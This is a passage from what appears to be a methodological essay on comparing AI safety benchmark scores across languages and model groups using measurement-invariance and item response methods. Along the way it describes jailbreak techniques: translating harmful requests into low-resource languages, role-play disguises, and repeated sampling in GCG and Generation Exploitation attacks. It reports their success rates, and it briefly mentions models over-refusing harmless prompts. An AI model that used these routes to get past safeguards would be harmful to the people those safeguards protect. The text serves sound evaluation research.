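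Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come close to the full design in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter base models on different data, gave all four the same post-training, and tested them before and after it on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. They averaged results over eight prompt formats and added multiple-choice questions late in pretraining so that the base models could answer in that format.

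On one set of scenarios, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Its post-trained version, given a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, did so 34% of the time. The model trained on extra examples of well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time both before and after post-training. The gap between the two models shrank from 36 to 25 points, though the system prompt may account for some of that. Tice and colleagues did not test loadings or intercepts, and four pairs would be far too few to do so.

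Tests with written answers also need a category for non-answers, such as repetition, incoherent text or a change of subject. For example, a base model might give 30 harmful answers, 20 refusals and 50 non-answers to 100 harmful requests, while its chat version gives 10, 88 and 2.

| Treatment of non-answers | Base, safe | Chat, safe |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 70% | 90% |
| Exclude | 40% | 90% |
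| Count as unsafe | 20% | 88% |

The apparent benefit of post-training ranges from 20 to 68 points, depending on how non-answers are treated. Excluding them may bias the comparison, because the requests a base model answers may be the simpler ones. An evaluator can report the share of non-answers first, then the comparison under each of the three treatments. If half of one group's responses are non-answers and the other group has hardly any, the two groups are not doing the same task, and a test of equal loadings would be premature.

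## Prompts in different languages

Early studies found that language models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which translated requests got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 79% of the time in such languages, compared with less than 15% in high-resource ones. Newer models have much smaller gaps. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reran the MultiJail prompts on 13 models, most from 2025 and 2026. Responses were unsafe 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The gap was under half a point for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but 17.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

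If a model fails more often in Swahili than in another language, it may have weaker safeguards in Swahili, or the Swahili prompts may be harder to refuse, perhaps because a translator changed their meaning. Failure rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Separating the model from the prompt

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tries to separate these causes with a single item response model for all ten MultiJail languages. For model i, prompt j and language L, it is

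logit P(safe) = aⱼ[(θᵢ + δᵢ_L) − (bⱼ + γ_L + τⱼ_L)]

This model adds one term, δᵢ_L (delta), to the multi-group model used earlier to explain anchors. δᵢ_L is how much safer a model is in language L than in English, so a negative value is a deficit. The ability θᵢ is the model's robustness in English, and bⱼ is the prompt's difficulty in English. The language adds γ_L to the difficulty of every prompt, and τⱼ_L is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, which is its DIF. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. Each prompt has the same discrimination aⱼ in all ten languages.

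Suppose a model has θ = 1 and a prompt has b = 0 and a = 1. The model responds safely 73% of the time in English. If δ is −0.3, γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5 in Swahili, the rate falls to 50%, a drop of 1.0 on the logistic scale. The model's own deficit accounts for only 0.3 of that drop, the language for 0.2 and this particular prompt for 0.5.

As with any such model, this division depends on the anchors and priors, so the average δ of −0.26 could equally be attributed to the difficulty of the languages. Differences in δ between models in the same language do not depend on the anchors and priors, so they are safer to interpret than the average.

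### Some models are least safe in English

The failure rate was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five for Claude. Grok gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For its non-reasoning configurations, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. The estimates of δ show a similar split, with GPT and Claude models generally less safe outside English and Grok and DeepSeek models generally safer.

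Counting each configuration separately makes the pattern look more widespread than it is. With one setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. If all ten languages were equally safe, chance would produce one or two such models. But four of the 16 are versions of Grok, so much of the excess comes from one developer. DeepSeek's model failed only about 3% of the time, equivalent to nine or ten of 315 prompts, so a few prompts could change which language ranks as least safe.

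The researchers repeated the analysis on XSafety, with one response per prompt instead of ten. English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, but not the same ones as before. The pattern appeared in eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations. This supports the general finding that English can be a model's least safe language, but it weakens the claim that the pattern belongs to particular families, since the families that show it vary with the benchmark.

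### Other explanations for the English result

A refusal in Javanese might only mean that the model did not understand the request. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's responses, such as a request for a translation. It found them in 4.0% of Javanese responses, 1.8% of Swahili responses, and less than 1% of Bengali and English responses. Even if all the Javanese cases counted as unsafe, Grok's failure rate in Javanese would be about 19.5%, still below the 22.0% in English. However, the check treated every refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so it would miss a model that refuses requests it only half understands.

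To check whether the choice of English as the reference language mattered, the researchers refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. The list of the 100 largest prompt gaps was less stable. The average overlap between two such lists (the entries on both, divided by the entries on either) was 0.38, or about 55 shared entries, compared with 0.018 by chance. Some change is unavoidable because a gap is a difference from the reference language, but if the list is used to choose prompts for repair, changing the reference would replace nearly half of them.

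The effect of writing prompts in English first is harder to rule out. A writer may refine a prompt until it works in English, and translation may then make it less effective. Lee and colleagues found clear evidence of this in their benchmark, which contains 1,235 tasks on national security and public safety in English and Korean. Many of the prompts hide the request in role-play or disguised text, and experts had refined them by testing them on mainly American models. The benchmark's risk score measures the harmful content of responses, weighted by severity, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 14 models, it was 10 points lower in Korean than in English.

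Lee and colleagues then reduced each prompt to a direct request of one or two sentences. The average difference in compliance between the languages shrank to 0.9 points. Five closed models still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, but five open-weight models complied 6.0 points more often. The direction of the gap therefore depended on both the wording of the prompts and the group of models.

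MultiJail's prompts are mostly direct requests, so elaborate wording is less likely to explain its results. Of the 61 configurations, 57 were of closed models, the group that remained more cautious in Korean, and the other four were of DeepSeek's open-weight model. XSafety provides some further evidence, and English authorship is less likely to explain its results. According to *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced XSafety, 13 of its 14 categories come from an existing benchmark. That benchmark was apparently Chinese, since the researchers had to remove sentences tied to Chinese culture.

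A model may show lower risk outside English because it is more cautious overall, rather than because its judgement is better. In Lee and colleagues' tests, some models refused harmless prompts up to about twice as often in Korean as in English. On a test made up only of harmful requests, such caution would count as safety.

### Prompts that change in difficulty

The median size of τ was 0.46. For a prompt with the average discrimination of 2.72, a gap of that size lowers the safe-response rate from 90% to 72%.

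For each language, the study reports the share of the 275 non-anchor prompts whose τ exceeds the size of the language's general offset γ. The share was 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali, another low-resource language. These percentages depend heavily on the anchors, which determine how much difficulty counts as γ and how much as τ, so they are not simple counts of biased prompts. Even ranking the languages by these percentages assumes that the anchors are equally sound in each.

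The estimates of τ were reproducible, with a correlation of 0.90 between two halves of the data and 0.89 between separate sets of repeated responses. But the repeated responses come from the same 16 models, so their agreement does not show that other models would have the same gaps.

Predictions for new models are a better test. When the researchers held out a whole model family, adding τ raised the probability of ranking a safe response above an unsafe one from 0.807 to 0.834. The estimates came entirely from other families, so at least part of each gap comes from the prompt rather than from one developer's models. A simple lookup of each prompt's average in each language still predicted better.

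When a whole language was held out, the item response model scored 0.875. Including τ made no difference, because the data contain no information about prompt gaps in a missing language. Baselines that rely on averages for each language scored 0.5, no better than chance, and a baseline that uses each model's overall average scored 0.701. The comparison omits an obvious baseline, the prompt's average in the other nine languages, so it is unclear how much the statistical model adds. The result suggests that prompts that are hard to refuse in some languages are usually hard to refuse in others.

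The study also reports that large gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons, but much of this pattern comes from one prompt. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 in the theft category average 4.02, compared with 2.17 for discrimination and injustice. Seven of those 18 are versions of a single request about car theft, with gaps from 5.0 to 8.6, and the other 11 average only 2.1. Weapons (2.70) and fraud (2.78) still average more than discrimination, but the difference is much smaller than the theft average suggests.

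### Mistranslation and cultural mismatch

The Bengali version of the car prompt is mistranslated and asks how to warm up a car. The judge marked 57% of the responses unsafe, but some may have been harmless answers to the mistranslated question.

Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali from 1 to 5 and found notable problems in 106, including 40 they rated poor or unintelligible. Yet automatic measures of translation quality correlated with τ at only about −0.10, which corresponds to 1% of the variance, and the native speakers' ratings correlated at −0.01. Most translations were good, so differences in quality could not explain much of the variation, and a few extreme cases hardly affect a rank correlation. Six of the 50 largest gaps involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

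Translation errors could matter much more in benchmarks that are checked less carefully. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 safety prompts each in Bengali and Malay. A language model's initial translations had error rates of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. Further revision by language models and people reduced the rates to 12% and 3%.

An accurate translation can still change what a prompt tests. Native speakers reviewed 30 MultiJail prompts with perfect translations but extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to American institutions, such as Social Security numbers, that mean little elsewhere. Five of the 12 also shifted in framing, for example by sounding less threatening in the other language. These differences are plausible causes of the gaps, but the reviewers did not examine well-translated prompts with small gaps. If mismatches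 were equally common there, they would not explain the gaps.

Even a well-translated prompt can test something different in a country with different laws. In the joint testing exercise described below, Canadian evaluators assessed responses in Cantonese. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt did not test whether a model would help someone break the law there.

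### Unequal loadings

The MultiJail analysis gives each prompt one discrimination value for all languages, so it assumes equal loadings and provides no evidence that they are equal. Its own checks cast doubt on this assumption. For comparable prompts outside the anchor set, logistic regression found non-uniform DIF in an average of 5.6 of the nine languages, though that number is probably too high if the test treated the 61 configurations as independent. Repeated responses to the same prompt were also more often a mix of safe and unsafe in low-resource languages. Flatter item curves would produce this pattern, but so would more prompts close to the models' level of ability.

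*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* estimated discrimination separately for each language, but on capability tests. About 100 open-weight models answered MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, a knowledge test in seven. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every language ranks the items identically and averages 1/m if m languages rank them independently. It converts to the average rank correlation between two languages:

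ρ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

| Item parameter | W on MGSM | Average correlation on MGSM | W on MMLU, by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| Expected if unrelated | 0.09 | 0 | 0.14 |

Items that are hard in one language tend to be hard in another, but an item that separates strong from weak models in one language often does not in another. In factor-analytic terms, the loadings differ greatly between languages, so metric invariance fails.

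Estimation noise would cause some disagreement even if the loadings were equal. In the earlier split-half check, with 51 models in each half, the two sets of discrimination estimates on MGSM correlated at 0.61 within a language. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with sample size, gives a reliability of 2 × 0.61 / (1 + 0.61) = 0.76 for the full pool. If two languages had the same loadings, their estimates should therefore correlate at about 0.76, well above the observed 0.10.

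The 0.61 figure may be too high, because related models probably ended up in both halves. The prior may also inflate it, because it most strongly influences items that nearly all or almost no models solve, and those items are the same in both halves but not necessarily in another language. Still, even a reliability of 0.30 would imply a correlation three times the observed one, so noise is unlikely to be the main explanation.

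Item difficulties also differ between languages more than their moderate correlation might suggest. On average across languages, 48% of the tested MGSM items and 32% of the tested MMLU items were significantly harder or easier than in English, after adjusting for the language's overall difficulty. These rates exclude the most stable quarter of the items, which served as anchors, so the MGSM rate represents about 90 of 187 tested items, or 36% of the full 250. The MMLU rates ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili, and the average without Swahili would be 24%.

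The split-half check did not cover difficulty, but a rough calculation shows how much of these shifts could be noise. If half of 102 independent models solve an item, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 0.20. If the errors are also independent between languages, the difference between two languages has a standard error of about 0.28, and noise alone would produce an average shift of about 0.22. The actual average on MGSM was 1.14. Noise may account for more of the shift on MMLU, where the average was larger (1.50) but fewer items were significant, as would happen with imprecise estimates.

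The DIF test also assumed that all items discriminate equally. If an item's discrimination changes between languages, its difficulty can appear to change too, so the 48% and 32% probably include some unequal loadings as well as unequal intercepts.

Model rankings were more stable across languages than the items were. Half of the MGSM items were selected using item parameters from one language, then used to rank models in another. The median rank correlation with the full test was 0.95 for models left out of the fitting. On MMLU it was 0.88.

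No published study appears to have estimated discrimination for safety prompts separately by language. The MultiJail data contain only 16 underlying models, far too few for this. Results from mathematics and knowledge tests may not carry over to refusals, but they make equal loadings across languages a poor default assumption.

### Automated judges in ten languages

A perfect translation does not guarantee the same test item, because the item also includes the judge that scores the responses. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated judge with human evaluators in ten languages. Government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries, together with the European Union, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance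 to jailbreaks.

| Language | Responses on which judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

In the human evaluations, the share of acceptable responses in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English share. In Japanese and Telugu, the disagreement between the human evaluators and the automated judge was as large as the differences between languages that the evaluators wanted to measure. They disagreed most often over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted. An automated score would therefore overstate a model's safety most in languages where it often responds that way.

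The human evaluations are also an imperfect standard. Each institute evaluated its own languages, usually with few people, so the high figure for Japanese could partly reflect stricter evaluators. Having bilingual evaluators grade responses in both English and Japanese would help separate the effect of strict evaluators from that of an inaccurate judge.

Politeness norms may also cause DIF. The evaluators noted that responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi often avoided a direct refusal, so string matching would miss some safe responses in these languages.

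Lee and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, agreed with human evaluators less on Korean translations of the prompts (kappa of 0.65) than on the English originals (0.80). The three-judge panel that performed best on the English prompts was less accurate on the Korean ones. Checking a judge only in English is therefore not enough to validate it.

For MultiJail, judge error seems to explain little of τ overall. The size of the gap correlated at only 0.10 with disagreement among three AI judges. Among the 100 largest gaps, though, the judges disagreed on 17.7% of responses, compared with 9.8% for the rest, so people should check these cases before calling them DIF. AI judges can also share an error, which their agreement would not reveal. The study's human check offers limited protection, since native speakers read the responses only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and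 the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other non-English languages.

### Translated, adapted and native prompts

Translating a benchmark keeps its items matched across languages, but it also keeps the harms and references of the source. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) instead defines 25 harm subcategories for each country, based on its institutions, online platforms and laws. *BabelSafe* (2026) derives its categories and rules from 17 regional sources of AI regulation and covers 13 language settings. Prompts written for one country can test dangers that a translated English benchmark would miss, but they have no matching prompts for other countries.

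Adapted prompts are a compromise that keeps the harmful aim but replaces names, places and institutions with local equivalents. Lee and colleagues produced four versions of 670 tasks, in English and Korean, each with an American and a Korean setting. This design separates the effect of language from that of setting. Moving the scenario to Korea lowered the risk score by about 4.5 points, averaged over both languages.

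The effects of language and setting are not always additive. For two of the 14 models, the difference between English and Korean was 7 to 8 points smaller in the Korean setting than in the American one. An evaluator who only translated the American scenarios would have overestimated the effect of language on those models in Korean scenarios. Adapting an item to a Korean setting can also change its difficulty. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered a request about obtaining an illegal gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon.

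| Type of prompt | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | Matched items, so analysts can test for DIF | Local harms, laws and references |
| Adapted | A realistic local setting with the same harmful aim | Certainty that the versions are equally difficult |
| Native | Harms and wording that matter locally | Common items, and so any direct test of DIF |

Scores are hard to compare across languages when a benchmark mixes these types of prompts. LinguaSafe combines all three in 12 languages. On its vulnerability score, where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.9 in Thai and 14.0 in English. Ning and colleagues found that the model was also oversensitive to harmless content in Thai. That oversensitivity could explain part of the gap, but the Thai items could also be easier, because the native prompts differ between languages.

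Educational testers can link two exams that have no common items if the same people take both, by assuming that each person is equally able on both. Native prompts in different languages could be linked the same way, since the same models can answer all of them, but this would assume that each model is equally safe in every language. A model's safety may differ between languages, and the comparison is meant to measure that difference.

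A benchmark can combine the strengths of translated, adapted and native prompts by including a separate set of each. A core set of translated prompts, checked by bilingual reviewers, can support comparisons between languages, while native prompts support comparisons between models within one language. Adapted versions of some core prompts would show how much the local setting matters. The benchmark has to report results for each set separately, because a single average would again mix differences in safety with differences in the prompts.

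## What may be compared when invariance fails

A failed invariance test rules out some comparisons but not others, depending on which parameters differ, by how much, and what the scores are meant to show. If the test included too few models to detect a violation that matters, the analyst should report that invariance is unknown and run the sensitivity checks described below.

### Decisions at each level

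| What differs between the groups | What remains legitimate | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The factors themselves | Describing each group separately | A profile for each group, with pass rates by type of request and no common factor score |
| Most loadings | Comparing models within one group | Rankings and changes over time inside each group |
| A few loadings | Comparing relations, such as how refusal changes with model size | Results from a model that lets those loadings differ |
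| Most intercepts | Comparing relations and changes, but not levels | No ranking of the groups |
| A few intercepts | Comparing factor means | Adjusted factor means beside the raw averages |
| Residual variances only | Comparing factor means, and raw averages if the scores are continuous | The reliability of the scores in each group |

The rows for "a few" parameters rely on partial invariance. Zhao, Vermunt and De Roover (2025) state that comparisons of relations remain valid when only some loadings are equal, as long as the statistical model captures the differences in the others. Researchers disagree more about comparing factor means. De Beuckelaer and Swinnen describe a range of positions, including one that requires only some loadings to be equal. They suggest that this leniency may come from a growing belief that survey instruments are hardly ever fully invariant. But comparing factor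 means also requires some equal intercepts.

The last row has an exception for pass/fail items, which make up most of the items in benchmarks. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that comparing raw averages of such items requires strict invariance. Their statistical model gives each item a hidden continuous response, and the respondent passes if that response exceeds a threshold. Suppose a respondent's expected response is 1 unit above the threshold. If the residual standard deviation is 1, the respondent passes 84% of the time. If it is 2, the rate falls to 69%, although the factor, loading and threshold are unchanged. Extra noise pulls pass rates towards 50%, which makes a group of mostly safe models look less safe.

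In simulations by Tse and colleagues, ignoring differences in residual variance produced, for example, a false-positive rate of 19.5%. They recommend comparing factor means under partial invariance when strict invariance fails. Item response models normally fix the residual variance, so extra noise appears as lower discrimination. An analyst who has found equal discriminations and difficulties with such a model does not need to test residual variance separately.

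### Freeing parameters without steering the result

Under partial invariance, the analyst frees a few intercepts, letting them differ between the groups, and keeps the rest equal. The equal intercepts determine the difference in factor means, so an analyst who decides which intercepts to free after seeing the results can sometimes choose which group has the higher factor mean.

Suppose four benchmarks each have a loading of 0.10 and the same residual variance in both groups. Group A's average minus group B's is 0.06, 0.05, −0.04 and −0.05 on the four benchmarks.

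| Intercepts kept equal | Intercepts freed | A's factor mean minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| All four | None | 0.05 |
| Benchmarks 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 0.55 |
| Benchmarks 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | −0.45 |

The last two versions fit equally well, because each leaves a discrepancy of only 0.01 between the two benchmarks it treats as invariant. However, they rank groups A and B in opposite orders.

Software makes this kind of search easy. Most programs print modification indices, which estimate how much the fit would improve if the analyst dropped a particular constraint. Many analysts work down that list until the fit is acceptable. With 30 to 80 models, the largest index may well reflect noise. Several precautions reduce the risk:

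- List the parameters that might differ, with a reason for each, before comparing group means. A judge that matches strings is a reason, and a large modification index is not.
- Set the smallest shift worth modelling and the largest number of parameters to free.
- Hide the group labels, so that whoever chooses the exceptions cannot tell which group benefits.
- If the pool is large enough, choose the exceptions using half of the model lineages and estimate the factor means from the other half.
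- Report the difference in factor means for every set of exceptions that fits about as well.

Luong (2024), in *Measurement Invariance Testing Using Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Alignment Optimization*, offers a tutorial on planning and reporting such analyses transparently.

With three or more groups, different pairs may be compared on different benchmarks. For example, the comparison of developers A and B may rest on benchmarks 1 to 3, while the comparison of A and C rests on benchmarks 2 to 4. Some critics of partial invariance regard this as a threat to validity in itself, since the two comparisons no longer concern the same test. The analyst can avoid the problem by holding one set of benchmarks equal across all the groups, but that set may be small.

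### Deleting flagged items can remove real harms

Deleting flagged items is simpler than modelling them, but it changes what the test covers. Of the 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 25 are in the harassment category. If 13 flagged items all came from that category, deleting them would cut the category's share of the test from 6.3% to 3.1%. The items might have been flagged because one developer's models do help with harassment more readily. Deleting them would then discard the evidence of that weakness and make the two developers' models look more alike than they are.

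Freeing an item's intercept has nearly the same effect on the group comparison as removing the item. The separate intercepts absorb the difference in pass rates, so the item no longer contributes to the difference in factor means and only helps to place models within each group. A report of adjusted factor means should therefore also give both groups' pass rates on every freed item.

People have to read the prompts and responses and look for the cause of a difference, because statistics cannot determine whether it belongs to the trait being measured. If the cause is a judge's error or a mistranslation, the evaluator should repair the item and run it again. If one developer neglected a type of request in training, the evaluator should keep the items in the score and preferably report a separate result for that type of request. If reviewers cannot find a cause, the evaluator can report the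 comparison with and without the items.

### How much the flagged items matter

Statistical significance does not show how much a violation matters, so the analyst should also calculate how much the shifts change the average being compared. If k of n items each shift by d in the same direction, the average moves by kd/n.

For example, Stewart and colleagues flagged 13 of 398 items when comparing OpenAI and Anthropic. The screen's statistic doesn't show which group an item favours or by how many points. In a severe case, if each of the 13 items shifted by 30 points in favour of the same group and the other 385 were unbiased, the average would move by 13 × 0.30 / 398 = 0.0098, or about 0.01.

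| Comparison on HarmBench | Gap in averages | Share of the gap that 13 such items could explain | Such items needed to explain the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed against open-weight | 0.269 | 4% | 357 |
| OpenAI against Anthropic | 0.023 | 43% | 31 |

The comparison of closed with open-weight models produced no strict flags, so its row only gives a sense of scale. A shift of 0.01 barely changes a gap of 0.269, but it would change the gap between the two developers to 0.013 or 0.033, depending on which one the items favour. If seven items favoured one developer and six the other, the net effect would be less than 0.001. Sampling error also makes the smaller gap uncertain. If the scores of a developer's models have a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between averages of 21 and 11 models has a standard error of about 0.019, even if all the models are independent.

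For item bias to explain the whole gap between closed and open-weight models, 357 items would have to be biased. Bias that widespread would be a bias in the test as a whole, which item screens miss.

For factor models, *Evaluating sensitivity of parameters of interest to measurement invariance* (2014) introduces EPC-interest, a statistic that estimates how much the comparison of interest would change if the analyst freed a given constraint. A highly significant violation may leave the group difference almost unchanged, in which case the groups remain comparable for that purpose. Sometimes the invariance model also appears to fit well even though a small remaining violation could overturn the comparison. Analysts cannot detect either case from a change in CFI, because CFI measures overall fit and not the effect on any particular result.

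Shifts that favour neither group on average still add uncertainty if the items represent a larger set of possible requests, because a different selection would have given a different balance of shifts. If the shifts vary independently between items with standard deviation s, they add a standard error of s/√n to the group difference, which educational testers call linking error. With s = 0.10, the linking error is 0.005 for a test of 398 items and 0.045 for an average of five benchmarks whose shifts vary by the same amount.

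### When modest differences distort a comparison

Short tests are therefore more vulnerable. For example, in *Non-equivalence of measurement in latent variable modeling of multigroup data*, Kuha and Moustaki (2015) analysed six yes-or-no survey items about depression, answered by 54,673 people in 29 countries. When they treated all six items as equivalent, Germany, the UK and France had similar average levels of depression. When they let some of the items differ between countries, the three averages moved far apart.

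Model fit did not determine which answer was right. Freeing any one item improved the fit, and freeing two, three or four improved it further. A likelihood-ratio test and AIC favoured freeing a fifth, which leaves only one equivalent item. The fit is then the same whichever item the analyst keeps as equivalent, but each choice gives different country averages.

Kuha and Moustaki also calculated the distortion in a wide range of artificial scenarios. They conclude that ignoring non-equivalence can substantially affect comparisons between groups even when the non-equivalence is not extreme.

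Suites of safety benchmarks are more like the six-item scale than like HarmBench. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks, so a 10-point shift in one moves the aggregate by 2 points, which is nearly as large as the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on HarmBench. For a factor with only two benchmarks, such as truthfulness in the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the same shift would move the average by 5 points.

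Evaluators can run a similar check on a suite. They refit the statistical model with each benchmark freed in turn, then with each pair freed if enough benchmarks remain, and record the difference in factor means each time. A conclusion is reasonably robust if the same group leads by a meaningful margin in every version. If the order changes, the ranking depends on which benchmarks the analyst trusts, and evaluators should report the range of differences instead of a single figure. Like the item screens, this check cannot detect a bias that all the benchmarks share.

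### Does a comparison need invariance at all?

Most psychometricians regard invariance as a precondition for comparing groups. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, by Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues, calls it essential for meaningful comparisons of averages. A group of researchers who study values across countries disagrees, as do some statisticians. Their arguments have different premises, and some apply to safety benchmarks better than others.

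Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that failed invariance tests are often a mathematical effect of bounded rating scales. When a country's average lies near an end of the scale, its respondents' answers can't vary much, which changes the correlations between items even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the questions mean different things in different countries.

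Pass/fail items show clearly that the effect is real. If 95% of a group pass one item and 50% pass another, the correlation between the two cannot exceed 0.23, even if every respondent who fails the easier item also fails the harder one. In a group where half pass each item, it could reach 1. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023) replies that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this problem. Item response models do the same for pass/fail items. The reply is correct in principle, but on a nearly saturated benchmark a small pool of AI models produces so few failures that estimates from the appropriate statistical model are very imprecise. *Against the Mainstream*, the rejoinder by Welzel and his co-authors, repeats that non-invariance is an artefact of differing averages and offers a mathematical proof. It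 mainly criticizes the standard form of multi-group factor analysis.

Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, argues that a measure can be validated by its "external linkages", meaning strong correlations with the things it should predict. He objects to treating "internal coherence", or how strongly the items correlate with each other, as the main criterion of quality. By his standard, a safety score might be trustworthy if models with high scores caused fewer harmful incidents after release.

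Meuleman and colleagues answer that such correlations already presuppose comparable scores. For example, adding 0.10 to the score of every model from one developer leaves the correlation between scores and incidents within each developer's models unchanged, but makes the comparison between developers wrong by 0.10. Correlations across developers can also mislead. If a judge favours the style of large developers, and large developers have fewer incidents because they employ more security staff, the biased score will appear to predict incidents. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make the general point in the title of their paper, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, although they share some of the concern about applying a single tool such as multi-group factor analysis too narrowly.

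A deeper disagreement is about what a score represents. Factor analysis is reflective, which means that it treats the trait as the cause of the responses. A formative measure is instead defined by its parts. For example, a household's total spending is the sum of rent, food and travel, which need not rise and fall together. According to Meuleman and colleagues, Welzel and his co-authors treat values as formative without giving enough theoretical reasons or discussing how hard such measures are to validate. If a measure is formative, though, unequal loadings do not count against it, because the score does not estimate a common cause.

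Some statisticians question the invariance requirement even for reflective measures. They point out that an average remains well defined when its components differ, just as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. The test is also usually fixed in advance, so it hardly matters that different items would have given a different result. They add that every remedy, including partial invariance, rests on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

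This defence works for claims about the items themselves. It is weaker when someone uses those items to predict behaviour on other requests, because the prediction depends heavily on which items were selected. Even a well-defined average may measure the wrong thing, since it includes the errors of judges and translators. The same critics accept that researchers must establish equivalence by other means, such as checking translations, and note that invariance tests typically cannot detect a bias that affects all items.

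### Counting harmful responses and claiming general safety

The dispute is easier to settle once it is clear how the score will be used. Suppose a company wants to know how often two groups of models give harmful answers to the 56 chemical and biological requests in HarmBench. That score is a count, defined by the requests it includes. The company can compare the two counts even if the groups have different factors, provided that both groups received the same prompts under the same conditions and the judge was equally accurate for both. A flagged item is not a problem in itself, because a harmful answer to it counts the same whichever developer trained the model.

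The claim that closed models are generally safer than open-weight models implies that the difference extends beyond the requests in the benchmark. One way to support this claim is to treat the responses as indicators of a common trait, which requires at least partial scalar invariance and a factor that can justifiably be interpreted as safety. The trait might also predict behaviour on kinds of requests that the benchmark omits, but that is a further assumption.

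Evaluators can also define a population of requests and draw the test prompts from it at random. The rate of harmful responses in the test then estimates the rate in that population, without any assumption about factors. Developers with large samples of real conversations could do this for their own users. HarmBench and similar benchmarks use prompts written or selected to cover certain categories, so the average result across those prompts does not estimate how often a model causes harm in ordinary use. Anyone who draws general conclusions from such a benchmark therefore assumes, at least implicitly, that it measures a trait.

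### When attack success rates can be compared

Counts can mislead too, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They examine attack success rates, the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves according to a judge. In their account, two such rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate make sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and the rates estimate those quantities accurately (measurement validity). Neither condition requires a common factor.

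Coherence often fails because researchers count success differently. In one published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, the Generation Exploitation attack had a success rate of 89% and the GCG attack had 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each prompt and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, whereas GCG produced one response per prompt. A prompt that draws out a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%, although with a slightly different judge.

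Repetition can also change which group looks safer. Suppose models in group A have a 10% chance of answering any prompt harmfully on each attempt, while models in group B always answer the same tenth of the prompts harmfully and never the rest. With one attempt per prompt, both groups give harmful answers to about 10% of prompts. With 50 attempts, the share of prompts that get at least one harmful answer rises to over 99% for group A and stays at 10% for group B. An evaluator who samples closed models once and open-weight models many times, because they are cheap to run, will find a large gap between equally safe groups.

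Validity depends partly on the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from the same earlier study. They judged that answering only one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety, and a developer that permits harmless political answers would look worse than one that forbids them.

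The other threat to validity is a judge that makes different errors for different groups. If α is the true rate of harmful responses, the expected measured rate is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

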